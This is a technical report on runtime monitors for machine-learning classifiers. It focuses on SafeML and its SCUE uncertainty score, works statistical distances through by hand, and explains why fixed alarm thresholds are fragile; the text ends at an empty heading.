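# From an out-of-distribution alarm to a bounded uncertainty score in runtime machine-learning monitoring

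## What a runtime monitor reports, and what a score can mean

A runtime monitor runs alongside a machine-learning model in operation and is meant to identify predictions that the rest of the system should not act on. Engineers add monitors because tests before deployment cover only the inputs that someone thought to collect, and because inputs in operation arrive without labels. A car, for example, gets no confirmation that it read a road sign correctly. Many monitors therefore compare incoming inputs with the model's training data, because models tend to do worse on inputs unlike that data. Monitors usually output an alarm, but some methods instead output a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for several quite different quantities.

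Developers might train a classifier to read traffic signs from a car's camera using photographs taken in clear weather, and the car might then drive into fog. *SafeML* (2020), by Koorosh Aslansefat and four co-authors, describes a procedure for such cases and tests it on small synthetic datasets and on simulated network traffic that contained attacks. That version could not handle images. In 2021, *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, extended it to batches of images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign.

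Before deployment, the developers train the classifier on a dataset they trust and check its accuracy. For each kind of sign, they then compute how the features vary across the training images and store the result. In the traffic-sign version, a feature is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, so an image of 30 by 30 pixels becomes three lists of 900 numbers.

In operation, the camera supplies images without labels. A single image reveals little about a distribution, so the monitor collects a batch in a buffer (15 images in the 2021 experiment). The classifier labels the images, and the monitor compares the pixel values under each predicted label with the stored values for that kind of sign. The result is a statistical distance, which measures how much the distributions of the two samples differ. Fog reduces contrast, so the distance should be large for foggy images.

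The car's response depends on how the batch compares with a threshold that an expert set in advance. If the images resemble the training data closely enough, the car acts on the classifier's answer and logs the comparison. If they fall slightly short (by 5% in Aslansefat and colleagues' example), the system collects more images or consults another source, such as nearby vehicles or a stored map. If they are far off, the driver takes over, or a remote operator does if the car has no steering wheel. This scheme assumes that a person has time to react. Buffering also takes time, and Aslansefat and colleagues concede that their method may not cope with a sudden shift in time-critical uses.

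### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The foggy images are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Clear photographs of the same roads would be in-distribution. Engineers also set boundaries by specification. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to work, such as weather, geography or time of day. The application scope is the setting for which developers built and tested a model. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give "public streets in Germany" as the scope of a stop-sign detector, and treat scope and operational design domain as the same thing. A car leaves that scope if it crosses into France, and in effect also if it stays in Germany but the country redesigns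 its stop signs. Scope compliance means being inside the scope, and it can be checked without the images. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests comparing the vehicle's GPS position with the permitted area.

If a classifier's operational design domain is "public streets in Germany", a foggy road in Bavaria is inside that domain but out-of-distribution for a classifier that has only seen clear weather. Data can also be in-distribution but outside the operational design domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images met their specification for approach positions and angles. They removed the rest, which would otherwise have left more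 than a third of the training data in-distribution but outside the domain.

None of these boundaries determines whether the model's answer is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced a separate term for inputs the model gets wrong. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, then x is out-of-model-scope when f(x) ≠ Ω(x). This scope, which is distinct from the application scope, belongs to one trained model, and another model trained on the same data would have a different one.

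An input can be out-of-distribution and cause no error. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard collection of small photographs step by step. At a moderate setting, the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still classified most of the altered images correctly. Errors also occur on in-distribution inputs. In the traffic-sign study of 2021, the classifier misread 15 of 450 ordinary test photographs of the 60 km/h sign. Test photographs count by convention as in-distribution, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs is not designed to stop those 15.

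Even a perfect OOD detector can miss some of a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector, which rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every other, on 27 datasets and two network architectures. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the model had never learned, and so was bound to get wrong, the detector still let through more than 7% of the model's errors in the median case. It missed more when the shift came from blur, brightness or deliberate manipulation. They concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard.

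Those experiments used small image classifiers, but the runway study of 2026 supports the same conclusion and includes fog. In the heaviest simulated fog, the model was wrong on 29.3% of the images. A monitor based on simple image properties, such as brightness and contrast at edges, rejected about 96% of the wrong answers and 94% of the right ones. It had detected the fog but could barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A monitor that read the model's internal features was more selective but missed most of the errors, rejecting about 27% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. Dario and colleagues therefore want to use both kinds in sequence and accept a high rate of false alarms in fog, arguing that such conditions are rare.

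Each concept has a practical weakness. No sharp line separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, so someone has to choose how much brightening or fog makes an image unfamiliar. The out-of-model-scope criterion is exact, but applying it requires the true answer, which is available in a labelled test but not on the road. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines the term differently, calling an input out-of-model-scope when the model's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its predictions rely. By that definition, an input that the model gets right by luck would be out of scope. This report uses Guérin and colleagues' definition from here on.

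### Distance, score and decision

A monitor can produce three kinds of output. One is a raw distance, which measures how much a batch of inputs differs from the training data, on a scale that depends on the formula. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024), a description of SafeML by a German software-engineering institute, reports such distances for traffic signs and for photographs of people. Artificially corrupted images were much further from the training data than ordinary test images, whichever formula the institute used. This is good evidence that the distance responds to corruption, but it doesn't show how many signs the classifier would misread at a given distance, because the comparison doesn't cover the model's errors.

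A score puts such a reading on a scale with an intended meaning, for instance from 0 for no concern to 1 for the greatest concern. A decision is an action: trust the model, collect more data, or hand over. Turning a distance into a decision requires a threshold, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that the original SafeML approach offered neither a threshold nor a systematic way to find one. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

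Confusing distance with confidence can reverse a safety rule, because a large distance is a reason to distrust the classifier and a large confidence is a reason to trust it. The 2021 traffic-sign paper contains this mistake in one passage, where the system accepts the classifier's decision if the *distance* is above the threshold. The rest of the procedure requires the *confidence* to be above it. A system that followed that passage literally would trust the classifier in fog, when the distance is large, and call the driver in sunshine, when it is small.

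### What a reading of 0.3 could mean

Suppose the monitor displays 0.3 for the foggy batch. This score might be the probability that the input is out-of-distribution. Among many inputs with this reading, about 30% would then come from conditions that the training data did not represent. We could not infer the error rate from this alone, because the classifier may perform well in those conditions. *SafeML* lists this kind of robustness among the limits of its method.

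The 0.3 might instead be the expected inaccuracy, the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong. In a batch of 50 images, that would be 15 misread signs, but the score would not show which ones.

The probability that an input is unfamiliar can differ greatly from the probability that the classifier is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image has a 0.3 probability of being foggy, and the classifier misreads 60% of foggy signs and 2% of clear ones. The expected share of errors is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.19. If the car had a classifier that handled fog as well as clear weather, the expected share of errors would fall to 0.02, but the probability of fog would still be 0.3. A score is called calibrated when cases scored 0.3 turn out positive about 30% of the time, so calibration depends on what counts as positive. A score calibrated for unfamiliar inputs will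 generally be miscalibrated for errors.

A third possibility is that the score is a p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the batch came from the training distribution. The scale is reversed, so small values are the alarming ones. A p-value of 0.3 means that ordinary batches would produce a distance at least this large about three times in ten, which is little evidence of fog. In their traffic-sign study, Aslansefat and colleagues kept a distance only if its p-value was below 0.05, so they would have discarded this one. The p-value also doesn't mean that the batch has a 30% probability of being ordinary. Calculating that probability would also require knowing the base rate, which is how often out-of-distribution inputs occur in operation, and how large the distances are when they do.

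Published descriptions sometimes mix these readings. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) extends SafeML with a score of the same name (SCUE). Its introduction presents SCUE as an estimate of the likelihood of out-of-distribution samples, but its method section defines uncertainty as "the expected inaccuracy". The method section's definition is the accurate one, because the score comes from a curve fitted to map distance to the share of wrong answers in labelled batches.

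### Two senses of "bounded"

Farhad and colleagues call their score bounded because it always stays between 0 and 1. They clip it, so a batch scores 0 if its distance is below the smallest seen during development and 1 if its distance is above the largest. These scores don't establish that the classifier will get every image right at 0 or every image wrong at 1. Limiting a score to this range adds no evidence. For example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, one of the measures used in SafeML, is between 0 and 1 by construction but is not a probability.

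In work on safety cases, "bounded" has the stronger sense that the unknown probability of failure lies below a stated limit, at a stated confidence level and under stated assumptions. Kläs and colleagues want to claim, with 99.99% confidence, that their detector's probability of overlooking a stop sign is at most 0.2%. The developers may make this claim if the detector misses the sign in fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images that show one. The observed failure rate is then under 0.15%, and the gap between that and 0.2% allows for luck in the choice of test images. The claim also assumes that the images are representative of German streets, that their labels are correct, and that the car never leaves the scope.

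A component can also attach a limit of this kind to its answers while it runs. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* describes a traffic-sign component in which a separate layer around the neural network adds the limit. In three example cases, the network detects the same speed limit of 50, but the layer puts the uncertainty, meaning the likelihood that the answer is wrong, below 0.2%, below 1.7% and below 100%. The developers choose the confidence level for these limits, for example 99.99%. This level describes how confident one can be that the limit holds, not how likely the detected sign is to be right. A limit of 100% gives a system no grounds for relying on the answer, however high the confidence level, because it rules out almost nothing.

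Even a well-supported limit usually applies to an average. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, notes that most theoretical bounds in machine learning cover the average error and give no guarantee for any particular input. The stop-sign detector could meet its limit of 0.2% over all German streets and still fail far more often in fog, if fog was rare among the test images. To claim a separate limit for fog, the developers would have to test the detector on enough foggy images to support it.

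## Measuring the distance between live inputs and training data

SCUE starts from a statistical distance between a batch of live inputs and a reference sample taken from the training data. The distances in SafeML compare one feature at a time. Developers therefore choose features that describe each input, usually reduce their number, and compute how much the distribution of each remaining feature differs between the batch and the reference sample. They then average the results. Each step can discard a difference that matters, and no score fitted to the distance afterwards can recover it.

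### Choosing and reducing the features

The simplest features of an image are its pixels, which the 2021 traffic-sign study compared directly. But a pixel at a fixed position may show the red rim of a sign in one photograph and the background in the next because the second sign sits slightly further to the left. Farhad and colleagues argue that individual pixels do not represent an image well. In their 2023 experiment, they instead used the last layer of the classifier, a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN processes an image in successive layers and condenses it into a short list of numbers, in this case 100, which it uses to assign a label.

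Farhad and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features, and the components are uncorrelated in the data used to find them. They kept the first 11 components, which were enough to cover at least 85% of the variance. In their plots, pixel distances separated corrupted images from ordinary ones only slightly, and the 11 components separated them more clearly. Because the features and their number changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

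Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the training data vary along them, so it can discard directions that would help detect something new. If all the training photographs show signs in daylight, for example, a feature that responds to headlight glare would hardly vary among them, and the analysis would probably drop it. The monitor would then lack the feature most likely to change at night.

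The last layer carries a similar risk, because a network trained to distinguish one sign from another may lose information that doesn't help with that task. In the runway study, the monitor based on the model's internal features was much less sensitive to heavy fog than the one based on brightness and contrast.

### Does the monitor need access to the model?

SafeML's developers describe it as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any model without knowledge of the model's internals. Reading the CNN's last layer weakens that claim. Farhad and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they use the CNN only as a feature extractor, which saves them from training an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) for the same purpose. The choice is convenient, but the monitor still depends on the internals of one particular network.

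The SafeML literature is inconsistent about whether the method is model-agnostic. *Keep your Distance* classes a rival metric as model-specific because it reads neurons near the end of the network, yet its traffic-sign experiment used features from the last layer. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a last-layer version of SafeML as "model-specific". *Q-SafeML*, published the same year with two of the same co-authors, still calls classical SafeML "fundamentally model-agnostic".

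The claim does hold for the distance formulas, which accept any two lists of numbers. The pixel version also needs the model's predicted labels, which it uses to group images, but it doesn't need the model's internals. A company that buys a classifier as a sealed product could therefore use pixels but not the last layer. Retraining changes what the last-layer features mean, so the developers would have to recompute the components, the reference distributions and any score fitted to them. A separate, unchanging network could supply the features instead, but it would also have to run on every image.

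### Five distances, worked by hand

For each feature, the monitor computes an empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) for the reference sample and another for the batch. The ECDF at x is the share of values in the sample that are no larger than x, so it rises in steps from 0 to 1. F is the ECDF of the reference sample, which has n values, G is the ECDF of the batch, which has m values, and H is the ECDF of the two samples pooled.

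Take a single feature with reference values {1, 2, 3, 4} and batch values {3, 4, 5, 6}:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x), reference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G(x), batch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)| = 0.5

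It ignores every gap except the largest. The Cramér-von Mises distance takes all of them into account. The textbook chapter *Comparison of two distributions* defines it as a sum of squared gaps over all pooled values z:

CvM = nm/(n + m)² × Σ (F(z) − G(z))²

The values 3 and 4 each count twice because they occur in both samples, so the sum is 1.375 and the distance is 16/64 × 1.375, or about 0.34.

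The Anderson-Darling distance gives more weight to gaps in the tails:

AD = nm/(n + m)² × Σ (F(z) − G(z))² / [H(z)(1 − H(z))]

The weighting accounts for chance fluctuations in an ECDF, which are largest near the median. A gap of a given size is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference near the ends of the distribution. The sum leaves out the largest pooled value, where the denominator would be zero. For the example, the result is about 1.79.

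The Wasserstein distance is the area between the staircases:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx = 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2

It is also the average distance the values of one sample would have to move to match the other. Here each reference value has to move up by 2.

Dowd (2020), in *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, combined this area with the Anderson-Darling weights and named the result DTS:

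DTS = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| / [H(x)(1 − H(x))] dx

For the example it is about 11.9. Dowd compared the tests on simulated data, mostly from normal distributions. When only the mean shifted, all of them performed similarly except Kolmogorov-Smirnov and a close relative, which did worse. The tests' performance varied more when the distributions differed in shape. In one simulation where the two distributions had the same mean and variance, DTS detected the difference 71% of the time, compared with 38% for the Wasserstein test at the same sample size. Greater sensitivity is not always an advantage in a monitor, because a sensitive test also reacts to changes that the classifier handles well.

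If we multiply every value in both samples by 10, as a change of units from centimetres to millimetres would, the results separate into two groups:

| Distance | Original values | Values × 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.34 | 0.34 | grows with the sample sizes |
| Anderson-Darling | 1.79 | 1.79 | grows with the sample sizes |
| Wasserstein | 2 | 20 | none |
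| DTS | 11.9 | 119 | none |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling distances depend only on the order of the values, so multiplying both samples by the same positive constant doesn't change them. The Wasserstein and DTS distances depend on how far apart the values are, so they change with scale. If a monitor averages Wasserstein distances over principal components, the first component will tend to dominate the average because it has the largest spread by construction. Developers can prevent this by dividing each component by its standard deviation in the reference sample.

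On real data, the measures can differ much more in scale. *Keep your Distance* tested a nearest-neighbour classifier trained to distinguish safe, moderate and dangerous driving in a simulator. For correctly classified data, the mean distance from the training data was about 1,570 by Cramér-von Mises, 8.6 by Anderson-Darling, 0.019 by Kolmogorov-Smirnov and 0.00003 by Wasserstein. For misclassified data, each mean was 3.7 to 4.5 times as large. The misclassified group was much smaller, which can itself affect a distance, but it remained farther from the training data when the experiment varied the number of points drawn from each group.

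Even two distances with the same name can have different formulas. Dowd writes the Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling formulas with absolute gaps instead of squared ones and without the factor in front. With those formulas, the example's Cramér-von Mises distance is 3 instead of 0.34, and its Anderson-Darling distance is about 16.6 instead of 1.79. Aslansefat (2020), SafeML's first author, acknowledges in *CDF based Distance Measure* having converted a set of distance functions from Dowd's software. Anyone who adopts a published threshold should therefore check which formula their code computes.

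### The Epps-Singleton test

Farhad and colleagues added a measure to SafeML that doesn't use ECDFs. The Epps-Singleton test compares characteristic functions. For a sample of values X, the characteristic function at a number t is the average of

e^(itX) = cos(tX) + i sin(tX)

where i is the square root of −1. Goerg and Kaiser (2009), in *Nonparametric testing of distributions*, give a geometrical picture of it. If we wrap the distribution around a circle of radius 1, the function's value is the centre of mass, and t sets how tightly we wrap. Two samples from the same distribution have the same centre of mass at every t, apart from chance.

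The test looks at only two settings, t = 0.4 and t = 0.8. Epps and Singleton chose them in 1986 because they worked best across simulations with nine families of distributions. The test first divides both settings by the semi-interquartile range, which is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a change of units has no effect. It then turns each value into four numbers, the cosine and the sine at both settings, and averages these within each sample. Subtracting one set of averages from the other gives a list of four differences, d. The test statistic is

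W₂ = (n + m) × dᵀ S⁺ d

S is an estimate of how much the four differences vary, separately and together, by chance alone, and S⁺ is its generalised inverse. A difference that chance seldom produces therefore counts for more. For large samples from the same distribution, W₂ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, normally with four degrees of freedom. In that case, it exceeds 9.488 about 5% of the time.

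The main practical advantage of the Epps-Singleton test is that its limiting distribution gives a p-value from a single calculation. SafeML gets p-values for its ECDF distances by bootstrapping, recomputing the distance on many random resamples. A monitor that uses only the distance therefore saves much less computation by switching to Epps-Singleton. The test also suits discrete data, such as whole-number pixel values, whereas the usual Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values assume a continuous distribution. In Epps and Singleton's own simulations, the test was usually more powerful than Kolmogorov-Smirnov but sometimes less powerful than Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises.

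The chi-squared limit is unreliable for small samples, so Epps and Singleton proposed a correction for when both samples have fewer than 25 values. The Python library SciPy's implementation, *epps_singleton_2samp*, requires at least five values per sample, so it would not accept the four-value example above. The test also assumes independent observations. Consecutive frames from a car's camera often show the same sign under the same light, so a p-value computed from them can make a difference look more certain than it is.

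### Why a distance between 0 and 1 is not a probability

*SafeML* states that ECDF-based distances are not confined to the range 0 to 1. However, the plain Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance always lies in that range. It can exceed 1 only when multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)), as in *Comparison of two distributions*, where n and m are the sample sizes and the factor is 5 for two samples of 50.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.5 means that, at some value of the feature, the shares of the two samples at or below that value differ by 50 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so the distance is not an error rate. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the samples stop overlapping, so a batch can have a distance of 1 without being extreme. For example, the batches {5, 6, 7, 8} and {105, 106, 107, 108} both have a distance of 1 from the reference {1, 2, 3, 4}, although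 their Wasserstein distances from it are 4 and 104.

*SafeML* estimated accuracy from the distances without a fitted curve, and the estimates could be far too high. One test used the XOR dataset, in which no straight line can separate the two classes. A linear classifier was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in the worst of ten rounds. Its estimated accuracy was 77% using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 99% using a combination of Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling. For four more accurate classifiers, the ECDF-based estimates were within nine percentage points of the accuracy in the worst round. The estimates were therefore least accurate for the classifier that a monitor most needed to flag. The project's current *Python quick start* includes a warning that a distance "is not a calibrated probability of failure".

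### What an average can conceal

Farhad and colleagues compute a distance for each feature and take the mean, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If all 11 features have a distance of 0.1 and one distance then rises to 0.9, the mean becomes (10 × 0.1 + 0.9)/11, or about 0.17. The mean would be the same if every distance rose from 0.1 to about 0.17. The monitor therefore reports the same number for a large change in one feature and a small change in all of them, although the classifier might work well in one case and fail in the other.

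The dilution is much stronger with pixels. An image of 30 by 30 pixels in three colours has 2,700 features. If a batch shows a sign with a sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels, only 75 features change. Even if the distance for each of these rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean would rise only to about 0.12, although the sticker might cover the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80.

The monitor could instead report the largest distance, which would be 0.9 in the example with 11 components. Arshadizadeh and colleagues do something similar with p-values. They compute one for each of the three colour channels and treat the input as out-of-distribution unless the smallest is above 0.01. (They also write that all three channels must deviate, but their formula requires only one.) This approach catches concentrated changes but raises more false alarms. If the channels were independent, ordinary inputs would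 trigger an alarm about 3% of the time instead of 1%. With 11 independent features, the rate would be about 10%, unless the developers made the limit for each feature stricter.

### Comparing all features at once

Neither the mean nor the maximum distance detects a change that is only in how features occur together. Suppose one component takes the values −2 and 2, another takes −1 and 1, and the reference sample contains all four combinations equally often. The batch contains only (2, 1) and (−2, −1), in equal numbers. Each component has the same distribution in both samples, so every distance in this section is zero, even though half of the combinations are missing from the batch. Principal component analysis doesn't help here because the components are already uncorrelated in the reference sample.

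A multivariate distance compares whole points and can detect such a change. Arshadizadeh and colleagues give the Wasserstein distance in this general form:

W(P, Q) = inf ∫ ‖x − y‖ dγ(x, y)

Here γ is a plan for moving the points of one sample onto those of the other, ‖x − y‖ is the distance a point moves, and "inf" selects the plan with the smallest average distance. In the example, half of the reference points are already in place and the other half must move a distance of 2, so W = 1.

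The energy distance is an alternative that doesn't require a transport plan. It equals twice the average distance between a reference point and a batch point, minus both the average distance between two reference points and the average distance between two batch points. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and about 0.38 in the example.

Farhad and colleagues suggest multivariate distances as a remedy for averaging, but warn that these tend to be computationally complex. For a single feature, the main work is sorting the values, and Dowd's method takes on the order of N log N steps for N values. Points in several dimensions can't be sorted this way. The energy distance requires the distance between every pair of points, which takes on the order of N² steps, and standard exact methods for finding the optimal transport plan take on the order of N³. For two samples of 50 points,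 N³ is at most a million steps, which a modern processor handles quickly. For samples of 5,000, it is about a trillion, and bootstrapping a p-value repeats the calculation for each resample.

Recent SafeML work has not settled whether measuring this distance is practical in a moving car. Arshadizadeh and colleagues define the multivariate distance but test each colour channel separately. They evaluate their system's potential to improve safety but not its real-time performance. *Q-SafeML* avoids high dimensions by reducing small images of handwritten digits to six principal components before classifying them.

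Multivariate distances can also require far more data. Two finite samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so their Wasserstein distance is above zero even when nothing has changed. This background distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for one feature, where N is the sample size, but it can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d) for d features when d is more than two. For 11 components, halving it could take about 2,000 times as many images, which is more than any monitor could collect in a batch before it has to act. Keeping only two or three components would reduce the problem but discard more of the variation that the monitor is meant to check.

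## Why a fixed alarm threshold is fragile

The original SafeML monitor raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold that the developers chose before deployment. A suitable threshold depends on the batch size, the reference sample, the features, the distance measure, the bad data used for tuning and the accuracy the developers accept. If one of these changes and the threshold does not, the monitor may raise too many alarms or too few, even if the classifier and the road stay the same.

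### Batch size and reference sample

For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a standard approximation shows how much two samples of a given size can differ by chance. Suppose a single feature has n values in the reference sample and m values in the batch. If nothing has changed, the distance exceeds the critical value

KS(5%) ≈ 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm))

about 5% of the time. With a reference sample of 1,000, the critical value is about 0.197 for a batch of 50 and 0.105 for a batch of 200. A distance of 0.15 therefore raises an alarm at the 5% level only for the larger batch.

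If the developers instead fix the distance threshold at 0.15 for every batch size, the rate of false alarms changes:

| Batch size | Critical value at the 5% level | Ordinary batches with a distance above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.197 | about 23% |
| 100 | 0.142 | about 3% |
| 200 | 0.105 | about 0.1% |

A team might tune this threshold on batches of 200 and later shorten the buffer to 50 so the car can react sooner. False alarms would rise from about one ordinary batch in 900 to almost one in four.

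Fixing the significance level and letting the critical value vary avoids this problem but can make the monitor too sensitive for very large batches. With 100,000 reference values and a batch of 10,000, the critical value is about 0.014. The monitor would raise an alarm over a gap of 1.5 percentage points, which may make no difference to the classifier.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how batch size affects the population stability index, a distance computed by sorting values into bins and comparing the share in each. The usual industry threshold is 0.2. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of about 30,000 records and drew each day's batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it raised none. The paper's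 comparisons between methods are less reliable. According to the paper's text, a stricter significance level leads to far fewer false alarms, but its tables show identical counts with and without it.

The size of the reference sample matters less once the sample is much larger than the batch. For a batch of 50, the critical value falls from 0.235 with 100 reference values to 0.197 with 1,000, but only to 0.193 with 10,000. The sample's contents can matter more. If all its photographs come from summer, for example, ordinary winter batches will have a larger distance from it at any sample size.

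Sample size has a stronger effect when developers use the most extreme value in a sample as the threshold. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines network intrusion detectors that set the threshold at the highest score among harmless validation data. If new harmless data come from the same distribution, each new item exceeds that maximum with probability 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of validation items. That probability is 1 in 1,000 for 999 items and 1 in 100 for 99. In one test, using only part of a day's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores stayed the same.

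### Features

A threshold chosen for pixel distances has no clear meaning for distances between last-layer features, because pixels and last-layer features respond differently to the same fog. The number of features also matters, because the critical values above apply to one feature, whereas SafeML averages distances over many, and an average varies less by chance.

For a batch of 50 and a reference sample of 1,000, an unchanged feature has a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.126 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.038. If the monitor averages 11 independent features, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.011, and only about 5% of ordinary batches would have an average above 0.145. A developer who used the single-feature threshold of 0.197 from a table would miss many shifts that a threshold of 0.145 would detect. If the features were correlated, the right threshold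 would be somewhere between 0.145 and 0.197.

### A procedure for choosing the batch size and threshold

In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad and five co-authors proposed a systematic way to choose both numbers. They tested it mainly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the classifier that labels driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. The safe driver stayed 30% below the speed limit, obeyed every sign and kept 5 metres from other cars. The moderate driver drove at the limit, ignored half the signs and kept 3 metres away. The dangerous driver exceeded the limit by 30%, ignored every sign and kept no distance.

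The procedure starts with a power analysis. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The team expressed the size as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. For two equally large groups, a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, a common approximation for the number of samples in each group is

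n ≈ 15.7/d²

A d of 0.5 requires about 63 samples, and a d of 0.25 requires about 250, so the batch size depends heavily on how large a difference the developers want to detect. The team calculated d between the training and test data. If the two sets came from the same distribution, d would be near zero and the required batch would be impractically large, so the method needs test data that differ from the training data in a relevant way.

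The largest requirement among the driver profiles was 91 samples. The team multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.3 and chose 120, or four seconds of simulated driving at 30 frames per second. Because consecutive frames are not independent, they contain less information than 120 independent samples would.

Next, the team trained the classifier, ran it on the test data and separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The mean distance between the misclassified points and the reference sample became the first threshold. On the simulator's first map, Town 1, the values were:

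| Distance | First threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 388 | 172 |
| Anderson-Darling | 9.64 | 3.61 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.087 | 0.02 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000138 | 0.000062 |

Some of these thresholds hold only for one sample size. The Cramér-von Mises distance grows with the number of samples. This is probably why, over the entire test set, the distance averaged about 1,570 even for correctly classified data, four times the threshold.

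The first threshold is only a starting point, because if the distances of misclassified groups scatter evenly around their mean, half of them fall below it. The team then raised the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, which for Kolmogorov-Smirnov gives 0.087, 0.089, 0.091 and so on. At each step, they counted the bad and good batches that raised an alarm. They preferred this search to the common rule of three standard deviations, which assumes a normal distribution.

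To count good and bad batches, the team had to choose an acceptable accuracy. They called a batch good if the classifier was right on 96 of its 120 points, or 80%, and bad only if it was wrong on all of them. A batch with half its answers wrong counted as neither, although a monitor in operation would have to either flag it or let it pass. The reported trade-offs therefore come from an easier task than the real one. A stricter definition of "good" would also change which alarms count as false, and so which threshold looks best.

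For the moderate driver, the search found a workable threshold for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which produced about as many false alarms as true ones. Chance may explain part of this. If the reference sample had 1,000 values, about 39% of ordinary batches of 120 would exceed a distance of 0.087 in any one feature. The curves had a similar shape for the dangerous driver, but the trade-off between true and false alarms was much worse, even though a missed error would probably matter most there. Two other maps gave similar results.

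The team also applied the procedure to traffic signs, where the classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors to tune the threshold. They removed one kind of sign from the training data, which lowered accuracy to 97.5% and produced errors mostly on that sign. A suitable threshold then completely separated right answers from wrong ones. But a kind of sign missing from the training data may be much easier to detect than a familiar sign that the classifier misclassifies. When Farhad and colleagues compared SCUE with the threshold method on foggy and frosty images in 2023, they calculated new thresholds because the published ones came from excluding a class.

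### A second estimate of the batch size

The t-test behind the 2022 power analysis compares means and assumes roughly normal data, whereas the SafeML distances also respond to changes in a distribution's shape. Farhad and colleagues therefore replaced it in 2023 with a bootstrap method. For a given batch size, they repeatedly drew random groups of correctly classified and misclassified points and measured each group's distance from the reference sample. A trial succeeded if the correct group's distance stayed below the critical value and the misclassified group's distance exceeded it. They estimated the power as the share of successful trials, and increased the batch size until the power was high enough.

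On the driving data, the bootstrap estimate was 140 samples, 54% higher than the t-test's 91. Farhad and colleagues regard the similarity of the two results as validation, but they use a t-test figure of 120, which includes the safety factor of 1.3 and reduces the difference to 17%.

Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that their method is valid. They point out that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton tests agreed on the batch size for traffic signs, where they used 50 images. This agreement shows that the result didn't depend on one formula, but all three tests used the same data and features, so a problem with either would have affected all of them.

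The critical value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also depends on the number of trials, because Farhad and colleagues divide the significance level by that number, a standard correction for repeated testing. Without the correction, their 10% level gives a critical value of about 0.18 for a batch of 50 and a reference sample of 1,000. With 100 trials, the corrected level is 0.1% and the critical value rises to about 0.28. Running more trials for a more precise estimate would therefore make the test stricter and require a larger batch.

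### Tuning for threats that nobody foresaw

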